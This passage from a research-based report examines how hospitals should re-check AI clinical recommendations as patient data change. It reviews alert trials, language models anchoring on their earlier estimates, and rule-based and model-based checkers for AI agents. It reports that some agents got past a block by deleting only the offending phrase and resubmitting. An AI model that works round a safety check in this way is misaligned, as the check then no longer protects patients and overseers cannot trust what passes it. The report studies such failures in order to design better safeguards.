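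Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. Whether or not that is right, a hospital could use the pattern to send different messages for patients who have taken the drug before and those who haven't. The drawback of a narrow trigger is that someone has to update it whenever a drug's label changes or the hospital adopts a new drug.

A hospital also has to adjust its triggers once they are running. Wu and colleagues propose a maximum override rate for each task. If clinicians exceed it, the hospital would test a new threshold silently and adopt it only after clinicians had reviewed the results. Exceeding the limit is a sensible reason to investigate, but staying under it is a poor target, because raising the threshold usually reduces the number of overrides even if it also suppresses alerts about real dangers. The review should therefore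 include a sample of patients for whom the new threshold produced no alert.

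## What trials of patient-triggered alerts have found

No trial appears to have tested a trigger for re-checking an AI recommendation. The nearest evidence comes from hospital alerts that prompt clinicians to reassess a patient or a drug, several of which researchers have tested in randomised trials. Some alerts about general deterioration were associated with fewer deaths. Alerts about kidney injury, which are closer to the case of the woman on vancomycin, have mostly changed prescribing a little, with no detectable effect on outcomes.

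### The Epic Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score from 0 to 100 for a hospital patient's risk of getting much worse or dying. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, built an alert system around it. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). When the score is 60 or more, the software texts the rapid response team the main reason for the alert, according to Becker's, a hospital trade publication. The team, usually a nurse and a physician or other senior clinician, then goes to the bedside.

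The software sends no message if the patient is receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert within the past six hours. The rules on intensive and comfort care do little harm, because a message would rarely change what staff do. The sepsis alert rule is riskier, because it applies even if nobody has looked at the patient.

The results, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, cover 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the alerts, deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

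This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over the same period could also have lowered the death rate. The unadjusted odds ratio is 0.76, so measured differences between the earlier and later patients account for about a quarter of the fall. Unmeasured differences may account for more. For example, the score uses nurses' assessments, and if nurses recorded more of these after their training, some less sick patients could have crossed 60 and lowered the group's average risk.

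The hospitals were also making other changes. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) lists a new sepsis alert with standard orders, a review of deaths at every hospital, and work on intensive-care staffing and beds. By June 2024, RWJBarnabas was reporting a 20% fall in mortality over two years. Most of that period came before the deterioration alerts went live across the system in March 2024, following pilots in four hospitals.

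The size of the effect also suggests that other changes helped. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, about 122 more had a rapid response call and 45 fewer ended in death, or about 33 fewer after adjustment. If the extra calls accounted for the whole reduction, they prevented one death for every three or four calls, which would be a large effect for a bedside visit. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients the teams would have seen anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the messages to the teams.

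Patients who score just under 60 can help separate these explanations. They were in the same hospitals, with the same sepsis orders and intensive-care staff, but their scores didn't alert the team. The alert is more likely to have reduced deaths if their death rate stayed level than if it fell as much as the rate among patients who triggered alerts. The comparison is imperfect because patients who score in the 50s are less sick and have less room to improve.

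*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a stricter version of this idea to study the same score at another academic hospital. It compared patients on either side of the alert threshold on four general medicine wards in 2021 and 2022. Patients one point above and one point below the threshold are almost equally sick, so a sudden difference in outcomes there suggests that the alert caused it. Patients just above the threshold had fewer escalations, meaning rapid response calls, moves to intensive care and similar emergencies. The result applies only to patients near the threshold and provides little evidence about the sickest ones.

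An increase in rapid response calls means opposite things in the two studies. In New Jersey, the call was the intervention, so more calls meant the system was working. On the four medicine wards, the alert went to nurses and physicians, who tried to deal with the problem before anyone needed to call the team. A hospital that judges a trigger by the number of emergency calls first has to decide whether it wants more or fewer.

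A randomised trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch provides better evidence that such warnings can save lives. Researchers assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a warning system that analyses nursing documentation as nurses enter it. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Nurses' notes may reflect a worry before the vital signs change, so a computer could partly detect that a patient "just doesn't look right".

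### Kidney alerts that only gave information

The woman's creatinine is a narrower signal, and alerts based on it have a longer record of trials. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes the first randomised trial, at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers assigned 1,201 adults with acute kidney injury to an alert and 1,192 to usual care. After seven days the groups did not differ in the combined measure of creatinine rise, dialysis and death. Clinicians in the alert group did not order more kidney consultations or creatinine tests, or prescribe fewer drugs that harm the kidneys. They seem to have either already known about the injury or not acted on the alert.

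A later analysis of the same trial looked for patients who might have benefited. They tended to be older or female, or to have a low usual creatinine, and their injuries tended to develop slowly. The woman on vancomycin would fit that description, and her normal-looking creatinine of 0.90 shows why an alert might help such patients most. But the analysis searched for these patients after the trial had found no effect, so its finding is a hypothesis for another trial to test.

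ELAIA-1, published in 2021, repeated the test with 6,030 patients in six hospitals. The kidney injury progressed, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group. In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without. No one has explained this difference, which could be due to chance because it appeared in one subgroup of only 765 patients.

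One possible explanation is that a bare warning prompts doctors to take the most obvious action, which is not always right. In the meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, kidney alerts made a consultation with a kidney specialist 45% more likely and exposure to ibuprofen-type painkillers 25% less likely. Intravenous fluids were 47% more common, but the plausible range ran from 14% less common to two and a half times as common. Fluids help some patients with kidney injury and harm others, so an increase would be a mixed result.

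### ELAIA-2: alerts that named the drug

The closest existing test of a drug re-check is the ELAIA-2 trial, reported in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023). It covered 5,060 adults in four hospitals of one health system in the north-eastern United States. All met the KDIGO creatinine criteria for acute kidney injury and had an active order for at least one of three kinds of drug: ibuprofen-type painkillers, blood pressure drugs of the family that includes lisinopril, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

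The alert was a pop-up in the electronic record. It appeared when a clinician opened the order-entry section of the chart, at most once a day per clinician, for as long as both the injury and the order lasted. It showed the creatinine level and trend, named the drugs, prompted the clinician to consider whether they were needed, and linked to the page for stopping them. For the usual-care group, the software logged the same alert silently, so the researchers knew which of those patients would have triggered it.

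Clinicians stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the usual-care group. The effect varied by drug.

| Drug | Stopped within 24 hours, usual care | Stopped within 24 hours, alert | Progression, dialysis or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen-type painkillers | 79% | 82% | No benefit |
| Lisinopril and related drugs | 62% | 71% | No effect |
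| Proton pump inhibitors | 17% | 22% | 31% with usual care, 27% with the alert |

Across the whole trial, 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group had a worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. The relative risk was 0.92, with a plausible range from 0.83 to 1.01, which includes both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size.

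The trial was very unlikely to succeed through stopping drugs alone. The researchers designed it to detect a 3.6-percentage-point fall in bad outcomes, but the alert led only 5.2 more patients in every 100 to stop a drug. To produce that fall, stopping the drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome in about 70% of those extra patients. Most of the injuries were also mild, with nine in ten patients at stage 1 and the typical injury lasting about a day.

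The apparent benefit for patients on proton pump inhibitors fits this reading. The researchers estimated that stopping the drug accounted for about 11% of it, with a range from 3% to 45%. The alert may have helped these patients in some other way, for instance by prompting tests. The benefit could also be due to chance, since it comes from one of three subgroups.

The researchers looked for harm from stopping each drug and found none. Patients taken off painkillers did not report more pain or need more opioids, and those taken off stomach drugs did not need more transfusions. But the trial took place only in teaching hospitals. After an interim check showed no harm, the researchers asked to extend it to the two non-teaching hospitals, and the ethics board refused. The drug alert was therefore not tested in the hospitals where the earlier alert had looked dangerous.

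The ethics board limited how firmly the alert could recommend stopping a drug, so stronger wording might have had more effect. The alert worked about as well for clinicians who had already seen it many times as for those who had seen it only a few times. The researchers made that comparison for another purpose, but it suggests that an alert that fires at most once a day per clinician does not quickly lose its effect.

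This design could alert too late for the woman on vancomycin. Her result arrives at 14:00, but the pop-up would appear only when a clinician opens her orders. If nobody opens them before 20:00, the nurse gives the dose before any alert appears. ELAIA-2 also tested only alerts about whether to continue a drug, and with vancomycin clinicians must also decide how much to give.

### Advice from kidney specialists

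The same group then tried replacing the standard message with individual advice. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a randomised trial at seven hospitals, the alert went to a "kidney action team" of specialists, who sent recommendations to the treating clinicians through the patient's record. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 7, 2025* (2025), clinicians carried out 34% of the recommendations within 24 hours. In usual care, doctors carried out 24% without being prompted. Rates of kidney injury, dialysis and death did not improve.

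Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, tried to act before kidney injury occurred. At one Chicago hospital, they used a machine-learning score to monitor patients whose creatinine was still normal for them, and randomised 180 patients with a raised score. For half, a kidney specialist examined the patient, spoke to the treating team within six hours and left a structured note.

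The score picked patients reasonably well, since 38.9% developed a kidney injury within a week. The consultations didn't help. Creatinine peaked 0.05 mg/dL above its starting value with early consultation and 0.03 mg/dL below it with usual care, and kidney injuries were slightly more common with consultation (42% against 36%). Both differences could be due to chance. The trial was small and could have detected only an average creatinine difference of 0.35 mg/dL or more.

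The treating teams fully followed only 19 of 56 recommendations to stop a drug and 10 of 32 to change a dose. In the usual-care group, where specialists came only when a problem had occurred, the teams followed five of six recommendations to stop a drug and three of four to change a dose. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that doctors are more willing to change a treatment after the creatinine has risen than when software predicts that it will. Doctors may therefore be more likely to dismiss a trigger that fires earlier.

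Churpek and colleagues also had trouble establishing a baseline. They used the median creatinine result from the previous six months, or the first result after admission for the 39 patients with no earlier one. They later found that 22 patients had probably arrived with a kidney injury that neither the researchers nor the ward had recognised.

Patients did better in a trial where care changed much more. Churpek and colleagues describe an international trial of 1,180 surgical patients with a raised marker of kidney stress in the urine. Half were to receive a full set of protective measures, including avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys. Staff completed the set for 47% of this group and 5% of the other patients. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of the first group and 22.3% of the second. The trial tested the care, not an alert, but it shows that acting early can work if staff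 follow the plan.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, Penda Health's decision-support tool for its Nairobi clinics, now responds to new entries in the notes, but an early version ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied that version at 16 clinics between July and September 2024 in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 visits. In July the rate ranged from 29% to 54% across clinics, and by September it had passed 80% at the clinic that used it most.

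Physicians reviewed 1,469 of those visits. Nearly all of the advice (99%) agreed with local guidelines, yet in 62% of visits the clinician changed nothing in the notes. Chen and colleagues cite this deployment, in which 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. The advice reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 visits. The researchers worry that clinicians took up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice, but the study had no comparison group.

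The automatic alerts in the later version solved the problem of clinicians never asking for advice, but some clinicians still saw the advice and didn't act on it. The randomised trial of that version was inconclusive, but a real improvement in care could be hard to see in the outcomes because most patients in such clinics recover whatever the clinician does.

### Why some alerts changed outcomes

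The table compares the hospital studies. In the fourth column, the first figure is for care without the alert or programme and the second is for care with it.

| Study | Who had to act | Action named | Change in care | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration score, New Jersey | Rapid response team | Go to the bedside | Team called in 25.3%, then 37.5% of stays | Deaths 23.1%, then 18.6% (not randomised) |
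| First kidney alert, Pennsylvania | Treating clinicians | None | No detectable change | No difference |
| ELAIA-2 | Any clinician opening the orders | Reconsider named drugs | Drug stopped in 55.9%, then 61.1% | Bad outcomes 25.3%, then 23.1% (not significant) |
| Kidney action team | Treating clinicians | Individual advice | 24%, then 34% of the advice carried out | No difference |
| Protective measures after surgery | Staff caring for the patient | A fixed set of measures | Full set in 5%, then 47% | Moderate or severe injury 22.3%, then 14.4% |

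**Who receives the alert.** RWJBarnabas sent alerts to the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse to reduce paperwork and delay. Members of that team can start treatment themselves. In the kidney trials, specialists gave advice, but the treating team had to place the orders and often didn't.

The trials don't settle whether it matters who receives an alert. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial of 15,965 patients, the warnings went to 39 ordinary physicians, and significantly fewer patients died within 90 days than in the group without warnings. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial that seems to favour choosing the recipient carefully. When software flagged sepsis in the emergency department and also notified a pharmacist, the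 typical time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. But the comparison group had neither the flag nor the pharmacist, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. None of these trials sent the same alert to different people at random, which would isolate the effect of the recipient.

The kidney trials support the explanation that alerts work better when they name an action, but only for prescribing. The alert that only reported the injury changed nothing, while the one that named the drugs led clinicians to stop more of them. Patient outcomes did not follow the same pattern. The kidney action team gave very specific advice without improving outcomes, while the heart-tracing warnings only flagged a high risk of death and still came with fewer deaths. Naming the drug seems to be an easy way to get a response, but it doesn't guarantee that the response will help.

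Whether staff have time to act on an alert may also explain the results, but this explanation has the least direct evidence because the trials rarely measured workload. A rapid response team has time set aside for emergencies, but a ward doctor who receives a note on diet, electrolytes and drug doses in the late afternoon does not. Churpek and colleagues suggest that busy teams may have found it hard to tell which recommendations were essential. Two British programmes that combined kidney alerts with a list of steps also fit this explanation, since staff completed the list for 40% of patients in one and 19% in the other. Both programmes may have shortened hospital stays, but neither clearly prevented worse kidney injury.

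Staff complete the response to an alert more often when it is a single, urgent step. In a Thai trial that the same review describes, a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. This suggests that a re-check of one drug should be sent as one question with a deadline.

Alerts can also fail because staff take the recommended action and it makes no difference, which none of these explanations covers. F. Perry Wilson, who led the ELAIA trials, lists this as a reason why alerts fail, along with the clinician already knowing, not caring, or having nothing specific to do, Rethinking Clinical Trials reports. ELAIA-2 contains examples of two of these four reasons. Clinicians were already stopping painkillers for 79% of patients without an alert, which left little room for improvement. They stopped lisinopril-type drugs much more often with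 the alert, but patients did no better, perhaps because those drugs both help and harm an injured kidney.

The case for reducing a vancomycin dose is stronger, because a blood level can confirm that the drug is building up. We don't know whether a re-check trigger would prevent dialysis or death, and a trial large enough to find out would probably need more patients than ELAIA-2. A trial that counted patients whose drug exposure rose above the target could be far smaller. If a trigger cut the share of these patients from a hypothetical 30% to 20%, a trial of about 600 patients could detect the difference, with a silent alert for half of them as in ELAIA-2.

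## What the re-check must consist of

A trigger does not help if the person who receives it glances at the order, sees that a creatinine of 0.90 mg/dL is in the normal range and clicks "continue". No professional body appears to have published a standard for re-checking AI recommendations. Four requirements seem reasonable, and each addresses a known way that re-checks fail.

- Current data. The reviewer works from the latest results and orders a new test if the deciding one is old or missing. For vancomycin this means at least creatinine, any drug level, urine output and newly started drugs.
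- A judgement that does not lean on the first one. The reviewer decides what the patient needs now before looking at what the AI system advised at 08:00.
- Authority to stop the action. The kidney action team could only advise, and the treating clinicians carried out about a third of its recommendations within a day.
- A recorded result. The record states the decision, the data behind it and what would reopen the question. Otherwise the next shift repeats the work, and software cannot distinguish an alert that someone reviewed from one that everyone ignored.

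### Asking the same AI system again

The easiest way to re-check a recommendation is to ask the system that gave it. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how well language models revise their own estimates. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went onto a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the patient's data alone and once with its own previous estimate added.

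The previous estimate increased the error in 46.2% of 4,580 later estimates and reduced it in 30.3%, and the average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. The result was almost the same in a second group of 2,000 patients, for whom the model predicted the need for vasopressors.

The researchers then kept the patient's data fixed and inserted an invented earlier estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising it from 10% to 90% moved the new estimate by 26.2 points on average, about a third of the 80-point increase, and by 24.5 points for vasopressors. Some influence from a real earlier estimate is defensible because it can contain useful information, but these were invented. The average error was 59 points when the invented estimate pointed the wrong way and 33 when it pointed the right way.

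In another experiment the earlier estimate stayed fixed and the patient's breathing measurements changed. Strong worsening raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points, while an equally strong improvement lowered it by only 25.6. Part of the gap arises because a low estimate has little room to fall. After the researchers allowed for that, the gap remained for moderate and strong changes and slightly reversed for subtle ones. A model like this could be slow to lower its risk estimate as a patient recovers. The man whose creatinine fell from 2.0 to 1.2 might then stay on a reduced dose that no longer treats his infection.

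These effects may be larger or smaller in the systems that hospitals buy. The tests with invented estimates and altered measurements used only Qwen3-8B, a small model whose predictions barely beat chance (a ranking score of 0.55). The harm from a model's own earlier estimates appeared in all eight models tested, but the largest had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

Stronger models are probably better at correcting their early errors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood cancer cases in three rounds. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 65.6% were still not fully right in the last, partly because the last round required a more exact diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3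 Next 80b corrected one of 14.

A hospital that re-runs the same system should therefore leave the system's earlier advice out of the input. Warning the system that the advice may be out of date is a poor substitute. When Zeng and Zhang told the model that its previous assessment might be inaccurate or outdated, the old estimate's influence fell by 1.3 points, but the average error rose slightly. They also tried a filter that kept a history-influenced estimate only when the patient's measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. The filter kept 5.6% of these estimates, and the results were no more accurate than those from a model that never saw its history.

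Hiding the earlier advice from the model is difficult because by 14:00 the 08:00 recommendation is an active order, and probably in the notes as well. One untested solution is to give the model facts (results, doses given, allergies) and withhold conclusions (risk estimates, the recommended dose, the reasons for it). Software can then compare the new recommendation with the old one and send any important difference to a clinician.

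The software should also choose which data the model sees. The models in the blood cancer study had to request each item, and the share of available information they obtained fell from 57% in the first two rounds to 26% in the last. A model that decides what to look up may therefore re-check a dose without seeing the relevant result.

### Fixed rules and a second model

A hospital can put a different checker between the AI system and the patient's record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of checker on AI agents that wrote radiology documents, such as a summary of who had been told about a finding. The patients were invented, and in 43 of the 91 case versions an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

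Six agents worked through every version three times, once with ordinary access controls only, once with 11 fixed rules added, and once with both the rules and a language-model checker. The rules tested, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The checker, a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, checked whatever passed the rules for overstated certainty, wrong dates and contradictions. When an action was stopped, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

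| | Access controls only | With 11 rules | With rules and model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Actions blocked | Not applicable | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that prevented an error | Not applicable | 71 (36%) | 191 (32%) |
| Unnecessary blocks | Not applicable | 125 | 404 |

The two layers together removed about a third of the serious errors, but the reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance. In one case where a rule helped, a scan had shown a blood clot in the lung that nobody had yet been told about. The agent's summary also listed a different finding, from an earlier X-ray, as already communicated, which could have suggested that the clot had been reported too. The rule blocked the summary because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent deleted the line and asked for someone to be told about the clot.

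Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any status claim that nobody had written a check for. A vancomycin rule that blocked every dose with an unfamiliar feature would probably also block doses unnecessarily. In this simulation an unnecessary block did little harm because the agent could rewrite its text at once, but on a ward it may delay a dose.

Most of the remaining errors broke no rule. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, and 58% of the false statements in those runs cited it. A larger checker model, tried with two of the agents, blocked about half as many actions but did not prevent more errors. In 24% of the runs with at least one correct block, a serious error remained, for instance because the agent removed the phrase that caused the block and resubmitted the rest. A block should therefore lead to a new judgement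 of the whole action.

A second model's re-check depends heavily on what that model can see. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct runs in a simulated patient record, 137 by AI agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. Six language models judged the originals and the copies without knowing which was which.

When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct ones. They did better when they also saw the agent's actions, and better still when they saw the data from the record as well, which cut false alarms to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and made the models worse at spotting misreported values. This fits the finding on earlier estimates, so a second model should get the order and the data but not the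 first system's explanation.

Rules and models caught different errors. The table gives the share that each detected, with the models deciding by majority vote.

| Planted error | Rules | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Order placed without the required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Value reported wrongly | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
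| Wrong code for the test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%. Of these errors, an order that contradicts the laboratory result is the most similar to an outdated recommendation, and a simple rule caught every such order. The study cannot show how many false alarms the rules would raise, because Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed them. The errors were also artificial, and each run contained only one.

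Some results suggest caution about relying on a model alone. Of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, nine came with an explanation stating that a reported value contradicted the record. MedGemma, the only model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none. False alarms would also be common in practice. If 1% of actions were faulty, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be right, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty.

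Models and clinicians can also differ in what they rate as dangerous. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, the AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework* showed a gap in the opposite direction for exercise plans.

*A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) reports that an AI assessor rated 98.5% of 400 exercise plans safe. Clinicians read 80 of those plans and rated 51 safe, 27 safe with a qualification and 2 unsafe. The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable, but the paper's explanation for the difference applies to any automatic check. The assessor could enforce only the constraints in the structured record, and a better model would not change that.

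### A clinician

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors notice dangerous advice. One at a time, 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose a dose of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The doctor then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had written it. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. The doctors could change their own dose, ask for a senior opinion and say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

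The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The share of unsafe ones stopped rises to 92% if we assume that senior doctors would have rejected those the doctors asked for senior help with. If 5% of recommendations were unsafe, as in the invented hospital, doctors would at these rates stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe ones in every 1,000. Stopping a safe recommendation does little harm if the doctor replaces it with a sensible dose of her own.

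Eye-tracking data from half of the doctors give some idea of what helped. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they looked no more often at the explanations on it, the chart or the monitor. Colleagues were more useful. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice, compared with 36% after safe advice, and junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones. But a colleague can also give bad advice, and two junior doctors gave in when the "nurse" argued for the unsafe recommendation.

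The rate on a real ward is probably lower than 83%. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told the doctors that the system was untested on live patients. The doctors had also just examined the patient and written down a dose of their own. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much writing down a dose first helped, but a hospital could easily copy that step. The re-check screen would show the pharmacist the new data, have her enter a dose, and only then show the AI system's dose.

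| Reviewer | Current data | Independent judgement | Authority to stop | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same AI system, shown its earlier advice | Only what the software supplies | Weak | Only if the hospital grants it | Automatic |
| Same AI system, run afresh | Only what the software supplies | Better, but with the same blind spots | Only if the hospital grants it | Automatic |
| Fixed rules | Only the fields they name | Strong, but narrow | Can block an order | Automatic |
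| Second model | Only what the software supplies | Better without the first system's reasoning | Can block an order | Automatic |
| Clinician | Can examine the patient, ask her and order tests | Strong if she decides before seeing the advice | Yes, within her role | Only if she writes it down |

For a drug like vancomycin, the best re-check is probably one in which rules confirm that the required results exist and are recent, the dosing software runs again to propose a dose, and a pharmacist or doctor decides. Nobody has tested this combination as a whole.

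### After the correction

A re-check does not make the AI system's later advice safe. In the cardiology part of the audit by Chen and colleagues, which covered 96 admissions with 457 decision points, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe step.

Clinicians judged 23% of decisions potentially harmful at admission, 28% in the middle of the stay and 29% at the last decision before discharge, a modest increase even though evidence had accumulated. Each system had access to its own earlier decisions, which may have contributed, but the audit did not test the systems without that access. The most common failure, at 42%, was leaving out something urgent, which a check of only the system's orders will miss.

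When reviewers rejected advice, corrections with reasons fixed far more errors than bare rejections did, and they worked as well in plain prose as in a structured form. But only 39.6% of the corrected cases had a sound decision at the next stage and no new unsafe one within two stages. The researchers suspect that systems kept applying corrections after the evidence had changed, so reviewers should state when a correction lapses. For example, "vancomycin 500 mg while creatinine is above 0.82" is safer than "reduce vancomycin".

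### What happens to the treatment meanwhile

A re-check takes minutes or hours, and the hospital has to decide in advance what happens to the treatment in that time. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, guidance on handing care back from AI to clinicians, describes a soft limit, which the system may cross but which signals that a handover is coming, and a hard limit, which it must never cross. For the woman, the soft limit could be a creatinine 25% above her usual level, which would send the pharmacist a message. The hard limit could be 50% above, after which nobody gives the next dose without a recorded re-check.

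Under the guidance, the system may keep adjusting the treatment, hold its output steady, or return to the last output known to be safe until the clinician takes over. The hospital should also set how long this period may last, what state the system goes into afterwards, and the conditions for switching it back on. A log should let the clinician understand the situation quickly.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers machines that measure the patient and adjust treatment themselves, such as automatic insulin pumps. It is not binding, and most AI recommendations fall outside it, but its advice on failure is useful. A device should have a fallback mode, a set way of behaving when it detects a fault. The design should allow for the time a person needs to respond and must not get in the way when that person takes over.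 In one example, when a sensor comes loose, the device alerts the user and continues the drug at a predetermined level. The device should also show how much drug the patient has had, the patient's recent vital signs and why the mode changed.

The same guidance describes how a machine can keep a patient's blood pressure normal by steadily giving more drug, so the pressure alarm never sounds while she gets sicker. The dose therefore needs its own trigger, such as a doubling within two hours.

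No single option suits every drug. The defaults below follow from how the drugs work, not from a trial.

| Treatment and change | Until someone has re-checked it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin, creatinine rising, next dose hours away | Change nothing yet, then hold the dose briefly if nobody has decided | With a half-life of 5 hours, an hour's delay lowers the blood level by only about 13% |
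| Lisinopril tablet, potassium 6.0 mmol/L | Skip the next tablet | One missed tablet rarely matters, and high potassium can stop the heart |
| Insulin infusion, glucose falling fast | Reduce or pause, and measure again within minutes | Low glucose harms quickly, but a long pause is dangerous in type 1 diabetes |
| Heparin infusion, platelets down by more than half | Stop, and call a doctor at once about a replacement | The drug may be causing clots, and the patient still needs protection from them |
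| Norepinephrine infusion, blood pressure reading lost | Continue at the current rate and call someone to the bedside | The drug wears off within minutes |

### Why an automatic stop can kill

Norepinephrine, the most widely used vasopressor, has a half-life of about 2.5 minutes, so only about 6% of the drug is left ten minutes after a pump stops. Pfizer warns on the label that a sudden stop may cause a marked fall in blood pressure and tells staff to reduce the rate gradually.

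Even the short gaps in flow during routine syringe changes can destabilise a patient's circulation, as Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*. Nurses change the syringes often because they are small. Cour, Bénet and colleagues (2016) say in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* that changeovers frequently cause this instability. Their own study used smart pumps that made the change automatically. A safety rule that stopped the infusion altogether would cause a much longer gap.

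The evidence on deaths is less direct. OR Manager reported a recall of Baxter infusion pumps that could appear to be running normally when they were not. Over five years, Baxter received 51 reports of serious injury and three of death that may have been connected to the problem. The pumps deliver many drugs, and OR Manager did not specify which ones these patients were receiving. But a patient in severe shock depends on the vasopressor to keep blood flowing to her heart and brain, and she may die within minutes if it stops.

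Returning to the last safe setting can be dangerous too. Suppose an AI system raised a patient's norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute over three hours as her sepsis worsened. If a fault then sends the pump back to 0.10, she gets a dose that was right when she was much less sick. The old setting is itself an outdated recommendation, and it is the better choice only when the latest change was clearly a mistake, such as a tenfold error made a moment ago.

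For infusions like this, the software should block the AI system's proposed change and keep the drug running at its current rate. A clinician can then adjust the rate in small steps while watching the blood pressure.

### The woman on vancomycin, from 14:00

At 14:00 the software compares the woman's creatinine of 0.90 with her usual 0.60 and with the 0.76 that the AI system had at 08:00. It exceeds the limit for both comparisons, so the pharmacist gets a message on her phone requesting a decision on the 20:00 vancomycin by 19:00. If the pharmacist doesn't answer, the request goes to the doctor on call. The order now shows that the dose needs a recorded re-check.

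The pharmacist looks at the results, the drug list and the urine output before she reads the morning's recommendation. She also asks the nurse to find out whether the patient has taken anything else. The patient has been taking her own ibuprofen since yesterday, and the nurse asks her to stop. The pharmacist orders a second creatinine and a vancomycin level for 17:00.

The creatinine comes back at 0.96, which confirms the rise. The vancomycin level is 15 mg/L. In the same single-container calculation, with a volume of 35 litres, the morning's gram would have left about 8 mg/L by 17:00 if the half-life were still 5 hours, and about 15 if it had doubled to 10. The measured level matches the longer half-life, so her kidneys are clearing the drug at about half the usual speed. The creatinine understates the problem because it lags behind an injury.

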